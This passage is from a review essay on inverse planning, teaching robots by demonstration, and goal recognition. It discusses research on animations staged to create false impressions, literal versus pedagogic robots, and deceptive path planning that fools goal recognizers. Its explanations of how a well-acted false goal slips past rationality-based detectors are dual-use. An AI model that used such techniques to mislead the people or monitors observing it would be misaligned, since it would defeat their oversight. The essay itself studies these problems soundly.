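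To create a plot twist, the program changes its target halfway through. In the first half it maximizes the viewer's belief that the robot is helpful, and in the second half it maximizes the belief that the robot is hostile. The robot pushes the cheese to the pink tile, apparently helping it, and then keeps pushing until the cheese is trapped against a wall.

Both formulas depend on what the viewer believes, not on what the robot wants. An inverse planner given the first animation would confidently infer that the robot wants to help, but it would only be recovering the impression the program was designed to create. The same is true of a human actor. A man who plays a miser well gives viewers strong evidence of greed, whatever his real attitude to money. Someone could also use the method to mislead an opponent, because the impression doesn't have to be true.

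Chandra and colleagues designed their program to avoid acting that looks unnatural. Their simulated viewer's inference allows for the possibility that a character is moving at random, and a script scores higher if the viewer infers that both characters are rational. Normally, 60% of the cheese's attempts to move succeed. The program can choose which ones succeed, but it loses points if the overall rate strays from 60%. A test for irrational movements or suspicious luck would therefore miss many of these performances.

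The program can also change what an action means by changing only the scenes that come before it. Chandra and colleagues started with a moment when the robot pushes the cheese east, away from both colored tiles, and asked the program for earlier scenes that would explain the push. In one, the table blocks a door and the cheese is taking the long way around to the pink tile, so the push helps. In another, the cheese is heading straight for the pink tile, so the same push hinders it. A video editor can do the same by choosing where a clip begins.

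*Storytelling as Inverse Inverse Planning*, a companion paper, connects these techniques to the literary theorist Karin Kukkonen's idea of "probability design", in which a storyteller releases information bit by bit to guide what the audience believes.

Chandra and colleagues showed the animations to 98 people and asked whether the robot was helping the cheese, hindering it or indifferent to it. Viewers could also answer that it was unclear. Some animations came from the program. In the others, the characters had the intended attitudes, started from random positions and followed their own best plans. The table shows how often viewers gave the intended answer.

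| Intended impression | Made for the viewer | Characters following their own plans |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 73% | 6% |
| Hindering | 62% | 29% |
| Indifferent | 73% | 75% |

Chandra and colleagues summarize one study by saying that viewers became nine times likelier to recognize the relationship between the characters. In the table, viewers were about 12 times likelier to recognize helping and twice as likely to recognize hindering, but no likelier to recognize indifference.

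The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the acting itself. In many of the ordinary animations, the characters had nothing to do with each other, so a helpful robot had no opportunity to help, whereas the program could choose a situation where help was needed. A fairer comparison would put a genuinely helpful robot in the same situation and test whether the performed help still looked more helpful. But the original comparison may be realistic for a machine that learns from staged video, because people who stage videos choose the situation as well as the actions.

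Chandra and colleagues animated a hopping lamp that pulls a box up a hill, and adjusted its movements to make a light box look heavy. They then showed 35 people pairs of animations and asked which box was heavier. About 96% chose the box that the lamp pretended was heavy over an identical box that it pulled normally, and 69% chose it over a box that really was five times as heavy. To most viewers, the lamp seemed to struggle more when it was pretending than when the box was heavy. A learner that judged effort by appearance would make the same mistake, and would be most confident when the pretending was most skillful.

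### Showing without a detour

In the tile task, people often had to leave the direct path because it might not cross the colors they wanted to teach. But sometimes a direct path is informative enough. Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger (2023), in *Guiding Inference*, imagine an office worker who can reach the copy room by two hallways, one of which also leads to the break room. If the boss is watching, the worker can take the hallway that leads only to the copy room, which adds no distance if both are equally short.

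To test whether people do this, Royka and colleagues asked 80 participants to reach a particular fruit in grids that contained rocks and three fruits. They told some participants that other people would later watch their path one move at a time and try to guess the target as quickly as possible. They didn't mention observers to the rest.

Of the 640 paths, 604 were as short as possible, and the two groups were equally efficient. All the people with observers said they had tried to make their target easy to guess. Any extra steps they took looked like slips, such as going one square too far and turning back.

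People chose different shortest routes when they had an observer in mind. Royka and colleagues ran the shortest routes through an inverse planner, which identified the right fruit sooner when the participant had an observer in mind. The advantage was largest at the start and shrank with each step, since everyone's target becomes obvious as they get close to it. It was also larger on grids where a single move could rule out both of the other fruits.

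This experiment supports the idea that people take a detour when they need one to be understood, not because a signal has to be wasteful. It also creates a problem for an observer who looks for wasted movement, because all 604 of these paths would score zero on the rarity measure from the island studies, which compares the distance traveled with the shortest distance.

People may still be able to recognize some efficient signals. Royka and colleagues showed 41 new participants 24 of the paths and asked whether each player had been moving alone or signaling. Their ratings correlated at 0.65 with the proportion of times each path had come from the signaling group. This correlation is fairly strong, but the raters knew that some players had been signaling. A boss who sees a worker walk down a hallway doesn't know this, unless the worker has just been scolded for slacking off. The measure was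 also rough, because a path that only one person had taken counted as a pure signal if that person was in the signaling group.

Some people who signal efficiently don't want anyone to notice they are signaling. Royka and colleagues give the example of walking faster than a stranger ahead of you late at night. You need to cross the street eventually, so you cross early to keep the stranger from worrying that you are following them. Crossing early works even if the stranger never realizes you did it on purpose.

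Efficient signaling helps a machine that only has to predict where someone is going, because the signal is truthful and lets the machine identify the destination sooner. But the machine may draw the wrong conclusions about smaller preferences. It might infer from the office worker's route that the worker dislikes the break room, when the worker only wanted to look busy.

An observer can't tell from one efficient path whether someone was signaling, but might be able to from several. In the earlier example, a woman who is simply going to X goes up first half the time, while one who is showing with α = 3 does so 93% of the time. Each trip to X on which she goes up first multiplies the odds that she is showing rather than doing by about 1.9, so five such trips raise them about 22-fold. Royka and colleagues leave open whether people make this inference from repeated actions. A woman who always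 goes up first out of habit would take the same paths, so it would help to move goal Y. If Y were straight above her, a woman who was showing would start going right, while one with the habit would keep going up.

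## Should a machine assume that it is being taught?

When a cook washes their hands an extra time to teach a beginner, a robot watching may wrongly conclude that the cook likes washing. A robot built to assume it is being taught would instead look for what the cook meant to show the beginner. But some cooks wash their hands twice without meaning to teach anything, and this robot will infer a lesson they didn't intend. Researchers disagree about which design is safer.

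### One payoff for two players

The argument that a machine should expect to be taught starts from a game described in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(*s*, *h*, *r*; *θ*), where *s* is the state, *h* is the person's action, *r* is the robot's action, and *θ* represents the person's preferences. Both players know the prior probability of each value of *θ*, but only the person knows the actual value.

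The robot always aims to raise the person's reward. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn that this person likes coffee, but it shouldn't want coffee itself. It gets better at raising the person's reward as it learns about *θ*, so the person gains by teaching it.

In the paper's main example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *θ* and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*.

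Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly better. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that assumed the person was simply making what they liked best could infer only that *θ* was below 0.5. If all values were equally likely beforehand, its average estimate would be 0.25, and it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this person. Fifty of each would have been worth 50. The person can therefore gain 4.1 on the second turn by making one of each on the first, which gives up only 0.02.

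In the best joint plan, the person makes one of each whenever *θ* is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. The example proves that acting like an ordinary expert is not always the best way to teach a robot that expects ordinary expert behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach. In their simulations with 500 random sets of preferences, a standard IRL robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from efficient ones.

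If people teach, perhaps the robot should interpret their actions as teaching. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) makes this argument with a simulated kitchen. A person wants soup, but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. On the second turn, the person waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that expects teaching infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup. A standard IRL robot fails to infer the recipe from the same actions.

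Fisac and colleagues then tried four recipes and varied how reliably the simulated person chose the better action. They measured this reliability with β, the inverse of λ in the Boltzmann formula. The table shows how often the pair cooked the right meal.

| Simulated person | Standard IRL | Person teaches and robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Less noisy (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
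| Fairly reliable (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve such games. In the paper's larger problems, the person again taught, the robot interpreted the actions as teaching, and the person ended up better off.

The kitchen results show how well a person and a robot can do when the robot is right about whether the person is teaching. The person ignores what the robot is learning in the first column and teaches in the second, and the robot assumes the correct behavior each time. The results don't cover a robot that misjudges the person.

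Even two players who both intend to communicate can misjudge each other. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who presses a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for red works just as well if both players expect it. People tend to settle on the more natural convention, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their best joint plan assumes the players can coordinate in advance, which they call infeasible in reality.

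### Grass or pavement?

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching it. A literal person is only doing the task, and a literal robot assumes this of the person. A pedagogic person chooses actions that will inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is doing so.

In one example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is fine and has to learn from a person's demonstrated route whether walking on the grass is fine too. If the grass is off limits, everyone takes the pavement. If it is fine, a literal person is equally likely to take either, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show the robot that this is allowed.

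If the person walks across the grass, both robots conclude that the grass is fine, but if the person takes the pavement, their conclusions differ. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the literal robot's belief that the grass is fine falls to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or one third. The pedagogic robot's belief falls to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were fine. If the person was literal and happened to take the pavement, the pedagogic robot may be certain of something false. If the person was teaching, the literal robot's belief shifts in the right direction, but the robot is less sure than it could be.

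We can score the robot's belief by squaring the gap between it and the truth, then averaging over both possibilities. A lower score is better.

| Person | Robot | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairs come in this order in any game with a shared payoff, although some may tie. Write U(person, robot) for the payoff, H₀ and R₀ for the literal person and robot, and H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic ones. The proof takes three lines:

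1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

So a pedagogic robot with a literal person never does better than a literal robot with a teacher. This compares the two mistakes but doesn't account for how common each one is. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot has the lower average error if more than 60% of people teach, and the literal robot does if fewer teach. A designer who knows that nearly everyone will teach could still reasonably choose the pedagogic robot.

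The first and third lines assume that each robot responds perfectly to the kind of person it expects, which requires an accurate model of that kind of person. The second line assumes that the pedagogic person's changes don't make the literal robot worse off. The argument doesn't otherwise require people to be rational.

The second line depends on the shared payoff. A deceiver changes their behavior to mislead the robot, so the inequality can reverse. The father at the tea party is neither helping the robot nor trying to fool it, so his slurping won't necessarily improve its inference. We therefore can't conclude from the proof which robot copes better with pretending or deception. A pedagogic robot could do badly at the tea party if it took the exaggerated slurp for emphasis and became even more confident that the father was thirsty.

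### People who were told to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the two robots on data from Ho and colleagues' colored-tile task, for which 60 people had signed up. There were eight possible reward functions, so random guessing would be right one time in eight. The pedagogic robot used Ho and colleagues' later model of showing, which also counts task reward, with the settings that best matched people's demonstrations.

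As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were told to teach. But when people were told to teach, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot, though the difference wasn't significant. This conflicts with the first line of the proof, so the people must have been teaching in a way that the model didn't capture. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot was more accurate.

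One likely difference is that some people told to teach didn't. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of them, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those told to do the task. In a simulation where 70% of people taught and the rest acted literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

People may also switch between the two within a single demonstration. A person who followed each model half the time best fit the group as a whole. The pedagogic robot was right 97% of the time with simulated people of this kind, but its accuracy fell to 90% again when each simulated person had a mix estimated from one real participant. The differences between people therefore reduced accuracy more than the average mix did.

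This explanation is incomplete, because a pedagogic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that these departures hurt the pedagogic robot more than the literal one. The zigzags in Ho and colleagues' other experiment were an unexpected departure of this kind.

Another experiment found that people asked to teach may just do the task well. In *Show or Tell?*, by Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), learners had eight seconds to collect objects whose values depended on their color and shape. Some teachers could then replay the same round while the learner watched. Their own score in the replay didn't count, so they could have picked up a single object just to reveal its value. Instead, most played for the highest score, and they did about as well as people who played alone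 and could see the values.

These demonstrations still helped. Pairs in which the teacher demonstrated scored an average of about 100 points, compared with 59 for people who played without a teacher and without knowing the values. The best move in this game already showed which objects were most valuable, so teachers had less need to change their behavior than in the tile task. A robot that assumed they chose every object for its teaching value would have been wrong about most of them.

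### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to fix the pedagogic robot by giving it a more accurate model of people. The mixed model predicted the demonstrations much better than either pure model, but the robot's inferences did not improve.

They use a small abstract example to show that one model can predict behavior better than another but infer goals worse. In kitchen terms, suppose nine people each want tea or coffee. Of the three who want tea, two take out a teapot and one fills the kettle. Of the six who want coffee, two fill the kettle and four grind beans. Two models of these people differ only about the coffee drinkers.

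| | Teapot | Kettle | Beans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants tea, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Wants coffee, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Wants coffee, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the behavior exactly. We score each model's predictions by multiplying the probabilities it assigned to the nine actions. Model 1 scores (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 0.0033, and model 2 scores (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008, so the actions are four times as probable under model 1.

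Suppose a robot sees the actions and has to infer the drinks, starting from the belief that tea and coffee are equally likely. The teapot and the beans identify the drink under both models, so only the three people who filled the kettle matter. Under model 1, each of them is equally likely to want either drink, so the probability it assigns to the three correct answers is (1/2)³, or 0.125. Under model 2, someone who fills the kettle wants coffee with probability 2/3. One of the three wanted tea and two wanted coffee, so the probability it assigns to the correct answers is (1/3) × (2/3)², or about 0.148. The paper mistakenly prints this value as (1/3) × (2/3)³, or about 0.099, which would be lower than model 1's, but the corrected value supports the claim.

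Model 2 scores better only because its error about the kettle happens to make up for another error: the robot starts from even odds, although twice as many people want coffee as want tea. If the robot started with a probability of 2/3 for coffee, model 1 would score 0.148 and model 2 about 0.128. Real robots usually have some other error too, so predictive accuracy is not a safe way to choose between models. A model can also improve its predictions by capturing habits that are the same whatever the person wants, such as walking slowly, and these don't help the robot infer the goal.

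Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) faced a related problem in *AssistanceZero*, where they trained an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft without seeing the plan. They compared eight models of a human player to train it with. Models that imitated recorded players predicted real actions best, but their small errors added up and they built too slowly. Models that combined imitation with planning predicted actions slightly less accurately, but built at about human speed and seemed to produce the best assistants.

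Real players needed significantly fewer actions with an assistant trained this way than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper. The assistant could also learn from corrections. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too high, the assistant broke the others. Laidlaw and colleagues built their model from recordings of five people, so the researchers didn't have to decide in advance whether players were literal or pedagogic.

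### When it helps to expect a teacher

Some later results look more favorable to robots that assume they are being taught. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, simulated one robot arm teaching another to arrange three blocks in 35 ways. A naive teacher learned only to reach each goal, while a pedagogical teacher also earned a reward in training whenever it could infer its goal from its own movements. If the goal was to put the blue block next to the green one, and red was already beside green, the pedagogical teacher would move green over to blue so that red was next to neither.

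The table shows the learners' scores after 100 demonstrations per goal. Each score is the share of goals the learner inferred correctly multiplied by the share it could reach.

| Teacher | Literal learner | "Pragmatic" learner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Pedagogical | 0.31 | 0.62 |

With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the four scores were much closer, ranging from 0.70 to 0.82.

The pragmatic learner did far better than the literal one even with a naive teacher, which seems to contradict Milli and Dragan. But this learner never assumes that anyone is teaching it, and it has no model of the teacher. It earns a reward for moving in ways that make its goals easy to infer, and it interprets the teacher's movements by considering how it would have acted. The teacher and learner also had the same kind of body, and the teacher confirmed or rejected every guess. The experiment is good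 evidence that clear teaching helps, but not that a learner should assume a person is teaching it.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) reply to Milli and Dragan more directly, pointing out that a person may be unable to correct a literal robot. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes. They start with two stacked blocks, and each adds one more, the person first. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side. The second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

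A person who wants the first shape has to place a block at the side, but someone who wants the second shape would also do this half the time. The move therefore raises the robot's belief in the first shape from *b* to only 2*b*/(1 + *b*). When *b* is 0.2, the new belief is one third, so the robot still thinks the second shape is more likely, puts its block on top, and builds the wrong thing. If the person had started on top, the robot would have been certain of the second shape. Whenever *b* is below one third, the person has no move that leads to the first shape, and assuming that the person is more rational doesn't help.

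A robot that assumes it is being taught can avoid this mistake. It infers that a person who wanted the second shape would have started on top, because that is the clearer signal. A block at the side must therefore mean the first shape, whichever shape the robot had rated more likely before.

The robot that expects teaching makes mistakes when the person is literal. Suppose 20% of people want the first shape and the rest want the second. The literal robot always builds the second, so it is right 80% of the time. The robot that expects teaching is always right with teachers. With literal people, it builds the wrong shape for half of those who want the second, so it is right only 60% of the time. This robot does better overall only if more than half of people teach.

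Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot is worth having even if its model of the person is inaccurate, because it responds more to what people do and so gives them more control. This is a good argument for someone who uses the same robot every day and can learn how it interprets each move, but it is much weaker for a robot that watches strangers or recorded video, because those people will never find out what it concluded. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's guarantee also requires every goal to have its own signal, the signals to carry no penalty, and the person to be almost perfectly rational. In Fisac and colleagues' work, for instance, a person whose actions were very noisy gained little from a robot that expected teaching.

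A robot might instead adapt to each person. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) compared how people and language models handle vague instructions from two kinds of partner, one who expects them to use context and one who is strictly literal. GPT adapted to the partner much as people did. Gemini tended to carry its mistrust of one partner over to the next, which people rarely did, and Claude did not adjust to the type of partner.

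Milli and Dragan suggest helping people become better teachers, and some evidence suggests this can work. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026), beginners used augmented-reality cues to practice giving demonstrations. They kept the skill after the cues were gone, and tests two months later suggested that they had learned a general strategy. Each group had only ten people, and an expert had chosen the kinds of demonstration to practice.

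The robot can also get people to teach better. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) tested a learner that tracks what its teacher believes about it and chooses its feedback accordingly. People taught this learner more informatively, often without noticing. But *Teaching is a Process* (2026) points out that teachers also change their signals to make up for a robot's weaknesses. A model of teaching based on one robot's users may therefore not suit the users of another.

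## Can plan recognition cope with someone who acts out a false goal?

A robot designed to treat demonstrations as teaching assumes that people want it to understand them. Plan recognition researchers have had to consider people who don't, because some build programs to track computer intruders or anticipate an enemy's moves.

Plan recognition means working out from someone's actions what they are trying to achieve and what steps they are following. When only the goal matters, researchers call it goal recognition, though many use the two terms interchangeably. As in inverse planning, the program usually starts with a short list of possible goals. *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, a conference tutorial by Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026), gives the example of a robot helping Alice with breakfast. Alice uses a mug for coffee and a glass for juice, and the robot has to tell whether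 she is making coffee or getting juice.

### Keyhole, intended and adversarial

Goldman, Geib and Miller (1999), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, describe a distinction that Cohen, Perrault and Allen drew in 1981. In keyhole recognition, the program watches people who don't know they are being watched or don't care. In intended recognition, people cooperate by acting so that the program will understand them. Later researchers added adversarial recognition, in which the actor opposes the inference and may hide the real goal or suggest a false one.

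These three kinds roughly match doing, showing and deceiving, but the father at the toy tea party doesn't fit. He doesn't care what the robot concludes, so for the robot this is keyhole recognition. But keyhole methods assume that a person acts as if nobody were watching, and he is slurping for his daughter's benefit. The categories describe only how the actor relates to the recognizer, not to any other audience.

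The same movement can also belong to different categories for different observers. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) mentions a soccer player whose feint confuses an opponent while signaling to a teammate.

In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) found that the "vast majority" of plan recognition methods were for keyhole recognition. Pereira (2020) explicitly limits his own methods to it in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*. Others do so implicitly, since many current methods assume that the actor is unobserved, rational and honest, according to Masters and Sardina (2019) in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*.

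The 2026 tutorial suggests that priorities haven't changed much. Mirsky and colleagues cover all three kinds of recognition, but they label the best-known work on deceptive paths "not a recognition task" because it takes the actor's perspective. The open challenges they list include people with several goals, teams and the use of large language models, but not deception.

### Hidden actions and false ones

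*Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents* (Geib and Goldman, 2001) describes an early program that handles actions a hostile agent hides, but not actions it fakes. The program has a library of a hacker's possible plans. To steal data, for instance, a hacker scans the system, breaks in, takes full control, copies the data and erases the traces. If the program detects a break-in and later finds that the event logs are gone, it infers that it missed a scan, which has to come before a break-in, and a cleanup, which would explain the missing logs. Theft and vandalism both fit this evidence, so the program rates them as equally likely.

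The program could fill in missing actions, but it treated every reported action as true. Geib and Goldman acknowledge that this assumption is doubtful when the actor is hostile. An analyst who reads that troops are massing somewhere should first ask whether the report is right. They suggest adding a standard model of noisy observations, which would help with mistaken reports. It wouldn't help if the troops really were there as a feint, because the mistake would lie in the conclusion drawn from an accurate report.

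*Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015), apparently written about ten years before it was posted, named "deception discovery" as one of three main themes for the field. It also described CADET, a program that planned army operations but could not reason about deception. Officers graded CADET's plans and those of human staff without knowing which were which, and the grades were similar (4.2 and 4.4 out of 10). The officers never felt that CADET's plans gave too little attention to the enemy. So a program's plans can seem to take account of an opponent even if the program cannot reason about whether the opponent is bluffing.

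Newer technology doesn't by itself remove the assumption. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) still defines the problem so that all observed actions are accurate and belong to the plan the actor is carrying out. A feint satisfies this definition because it is part of the actor's plan, but the program will go wrong if it treats the feint as a real step toward the false goal.

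### Comparing the costs

Ramírez and Geffner (2009, 2010) developed a method that doesn't need a library of plans. For each possible goal, a planning program finds the most efficient plan that includes the observed actions and the most efficient plan that leaves out at least one of them. Comparing the two plans shows how far out of their way the person has gone if they are pursuing that goal. The smaller the detour, the more likely the goal.

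Imagine a hall with a tiled floor where people move one tile at a time, north, south, east or west. Room A is five tiles east and five north of the entrance, and room B is five tiles west and five north. A woman comes in and takes two steps east.

| Possible goal | Cheapest route with these two steps | Cheapest route otherwise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Room B | 14 | 10 | 4 |

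If she wants A, she has lost nothing, because she could equally well have started by going north. If she wants B, she has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. The recognizer turns these differences into probabilities:

P(goal | actions) ∝ exp(−β × difference) × P(goal)

β again sets how efficient people are in the recognizer's model. If β is 1 and both rooms were equally likely beforehand, A gets a weight of 1 and B gets exp(−4), or about 0.018. After rescaling, A has a probability of 98%. Masters and Sardina prefer this version. Ramírez and Geffner originally used 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β × difference)) as the weight, which gives A 97%.

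If the woman wants B and is acting out A, the recognizer assigns a high probability to the wrong goal. Three more steps east would raise the probability it assigns to A above 99.99%. As with the pretend sips, the calculation treats a deliberate act as an unlikely error.

Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, found a simpler formula for movement through space that gives the same result in all but one set of conditions and takes less than half the time. It compares the distance left to each goal with the distance to that goal from the start. After two steps east, A is two steps closer and B is two steps farther away, so the gap is still four. The recognizer therefore doesn't need the path the woman took.

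That saves computation but throws away evidence. If she walks back to the entrance, the probabilities return to 50% each, and the result doesn't show that she ever seemed to be going to A. A person watching her would probably wonder why she had turned around.

### The last deceptive point

The woman can't keep up the act indefinitely if she has to reach B. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina (2017) call a step deceptive if the recognizer rates some other goal at least as likely as the real one. The last deceptive point is the last such step on a path. After it, the recognizer rates the real goal as more likely than any other until the person arrives.

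Around each goal there is also an area where the recognizer rates that goal highest, whatever route the person took. In the hall, the area around B includes every tile within four steps of B, because those tiles are all closer to B than to A. A recognizer used only to identify where people are going can therefore correct an early wrong guess, though perhaps too late to be useful.

Experimental evidence supports this. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked 69 people, who were alert to possible deception, to judge where simulated agents were going. The participants judged deceptive agents less reliably than honest ones, but the real destination became clearer as the agents took more steps.

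Masters and Sardina's conclusion that a complete path is always truthful in the end holds only if the recognizer observes the whole path and has the real goal on its list. It must also observe the person stopping, because someone on the way to a third room might walk past B's door. Masters and Sardina state this condition in a footnote, where they assume one extra observation of the person staying at the goal.

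Many performances don't meet these conditions. Suppose a politician goes to a soup kitchen so that photographers can take pictures of him serving lunch. He takes the shortest route, puts on an apron and serves soup until the photographers leave. A recognizer that only predicts destinations will be right about him. One that has to choose between "feed people" and "get lunch" will pick "feed people", and nothing he does in front of the cameras will contradict it. His real goal is publicity, which isn't a destination and may not be among the recognizer's candidate goals. The photographers' footage won't show what he does after they leave, which might reveal that goal.

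The father at the tea party is similar, because the robot will never see a later step that reveals what he really wanted from the cup.

### Confidence that falls when behavior looks odd

A recognizer could at least become less certain when someone's behavior stops making sense, but Ramírez and Geffner's original formula can become more certain. Suppose the woman takes her two steps east, then walks a four-step square back to the same tile. The loop adds four steps to the route to either room, so it is no evidence of which one she wants. Yet the formula raises the probability of A from 96.5% to 98.2%.

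Masters and Sardina proved that this happens whenever behavior becomes more wasteful by the same amount for every goal. They also found that the recognizer can switch between goals, giving each a high probability in turn. In one example, as a walker zigzagged across a grid, the recognizer gave one goal a probability of 98% and about six steps later gave another more than 99%.

To fix this, they introduced a measure of how rational the behavior looks. For each goal, they divide the least effort needed to reach it by the least effort needed if the plan must include what the person did, and they take the highest result. Someone on an efficient path to any of the goals scores 1, and the score falls as they waste more effort whichever goal they have. If a cook might be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup, peeling potatoes is efficient for one of these dishes. Heating the oven doesn't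 help with any of them, so it lowers the score.

Masters and Sardina then replaced the fixed β with this score raised to a power γ, which controls how quickly confidence falls. The table applies both formulas to the woman in the hall, with γ = 2, as in their examples. After one loop, her score is 10/14, or about 0.71, so β is about 0.51.

| What the woman does | Confidence in A, original formula | Confidence in A, adjusted formula |
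|---|---|---|
| Two steps east | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| Two steps east and one loop | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Two steps east and four loops | 98.2% | 64.4% |
| Five steps east, no loops | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The adjusted formula handles the loops sensibly, but it doesn't help with the acting in the last row. A woman who acts out A by walking efficiently toward it scores 1, so the recognizer's confidence doesn't drop. The method detects behavior that doesn't suit any goal, so it misses a good performance, which suits the false goal very well.

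Masters and Sardina suggest that a drop in confidence could warn of possible deception. It might be worth having a person check such cases, though confidence can also drop when someone is drunk or is avoiding something the recognizer doesn't know about, such as a wet floor. Someone who paces back and forth to show that a tile is safe could set off the warning too.

People don't seem to need efficient movement to recognize a goal. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* tests several recognition algorithms on data from experiments by Berkovitz (2018), in which people often identified goals quickly and correctly from movements that were far from efficient, and took longer with efficient ones. If inefficient movements can be the clearest ones to people, a recognizer that lowers its confidence whenever effort is wasted may discard useful evidence.

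### An observer who won't change their mind

*Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Kirley and Smith, 2021) distinguishes a person's actual goal from the goal an observer will believe they have, and its model predicts the latter. The model doesn't estimate whether the actor wants to deceive, so it can't detect a performance, but it can show why a human observer might continue to believe the false goal is real.

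The model's observer has three human weaknesses: clinging to earlier beliefs, noticing only one event at a time, and forgetting. To represent the first, the model uses the observer's belief after each step as the prior for the next. Suppose the woman takes two steps east, turns around and walks west until she is two tiles west of the entrance. The ordinary recognizer now gives B a probability of 98%, but a recognizer that carries its beliefs forward, with β still at 1, gives A a probability of 88%.

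This happens because the cost difference at each step already reflects the whole walk, so multiplying it by the previous belief counts the early steps again. The robot at the tea party made a similar mistake when it treated every sip as independent evidence of thirst.

The full model also makes the observer more confident when a step fits what they expected. In one example, a walker zigzags between two goals and finally reaches a third, which is the real one. The ordinary recognizer gives the third goal 49%, more than either of the others. The full model gives it only 4% and gives 96% to a goal the walker never reached, so its observer is still deceived after the walker arrives.

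These figures come from calculations, not from people, and Masters and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to calculate the effects of attention and memory. Still, they raise a practical problem for anyone who uses human judgments to train or check a recognizer, because people who label a video may stick with their first impression after the behavior has contradicted it. A companion article, *Extended Goal Recognition: Lessons from Magic* (Masters, Smith and Kirley, 2021), uses stage magic as a practical demonstration of how people recognize goals, although a magician's audience has agreed to be fooled.

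### Recognizers that expect deception

*Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents Through Planning and Gaze* (Le et al., 2021) combined people's moves with where they looked to infer their goals. It used data from 30 people playing a navigation game and 40 playing *Ticket to Ride*, a competitive board game about building railway routes. In both studies, one of its models gave promising results compared with the previous best method. Gaze can reveal an interest that someone's moves conceal, but it is also ambiguous, because people look at things for many reasons and can choose where to look.

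*Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) treats the actor and observer as players in a game. Earlier work usually assumed that the deceiver knew how the observer made inferences, and didn't address how the observer should interpret movement that might be deceptive. The 2025 paper also addresses that question, and the answer depends partly on how often people deceive. An observer who always trusts two steps east will be wrong about the woman acting out A, but never trusting them would mean misjudging everyone who is really going there. The observer's problem is a special case of inferring the mode of an act together with its goal.

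*Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) tries to make recognition more realistic by testing recognizers on a wider variety of plans, but keeps Ramírez and Geffner's definition of the problem. The added variety should help with people who pursue a goal in an unusual way. It doesn't address people who only pretend to pursue a goal, since a planning program given a goal produces plans to achieve it.

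*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) points out that standard recognizers usually treat each encounter separately and don't adapt to an opponent they meet repeatedly. Its experiments use a neural network that can learn across encounters. With enough experience, such an observer could learn that two steps east often come before a trip to room B. But it needs to find out what people's real goals were, which is easy when they walk into a room and much harder when they put down an empty cup.

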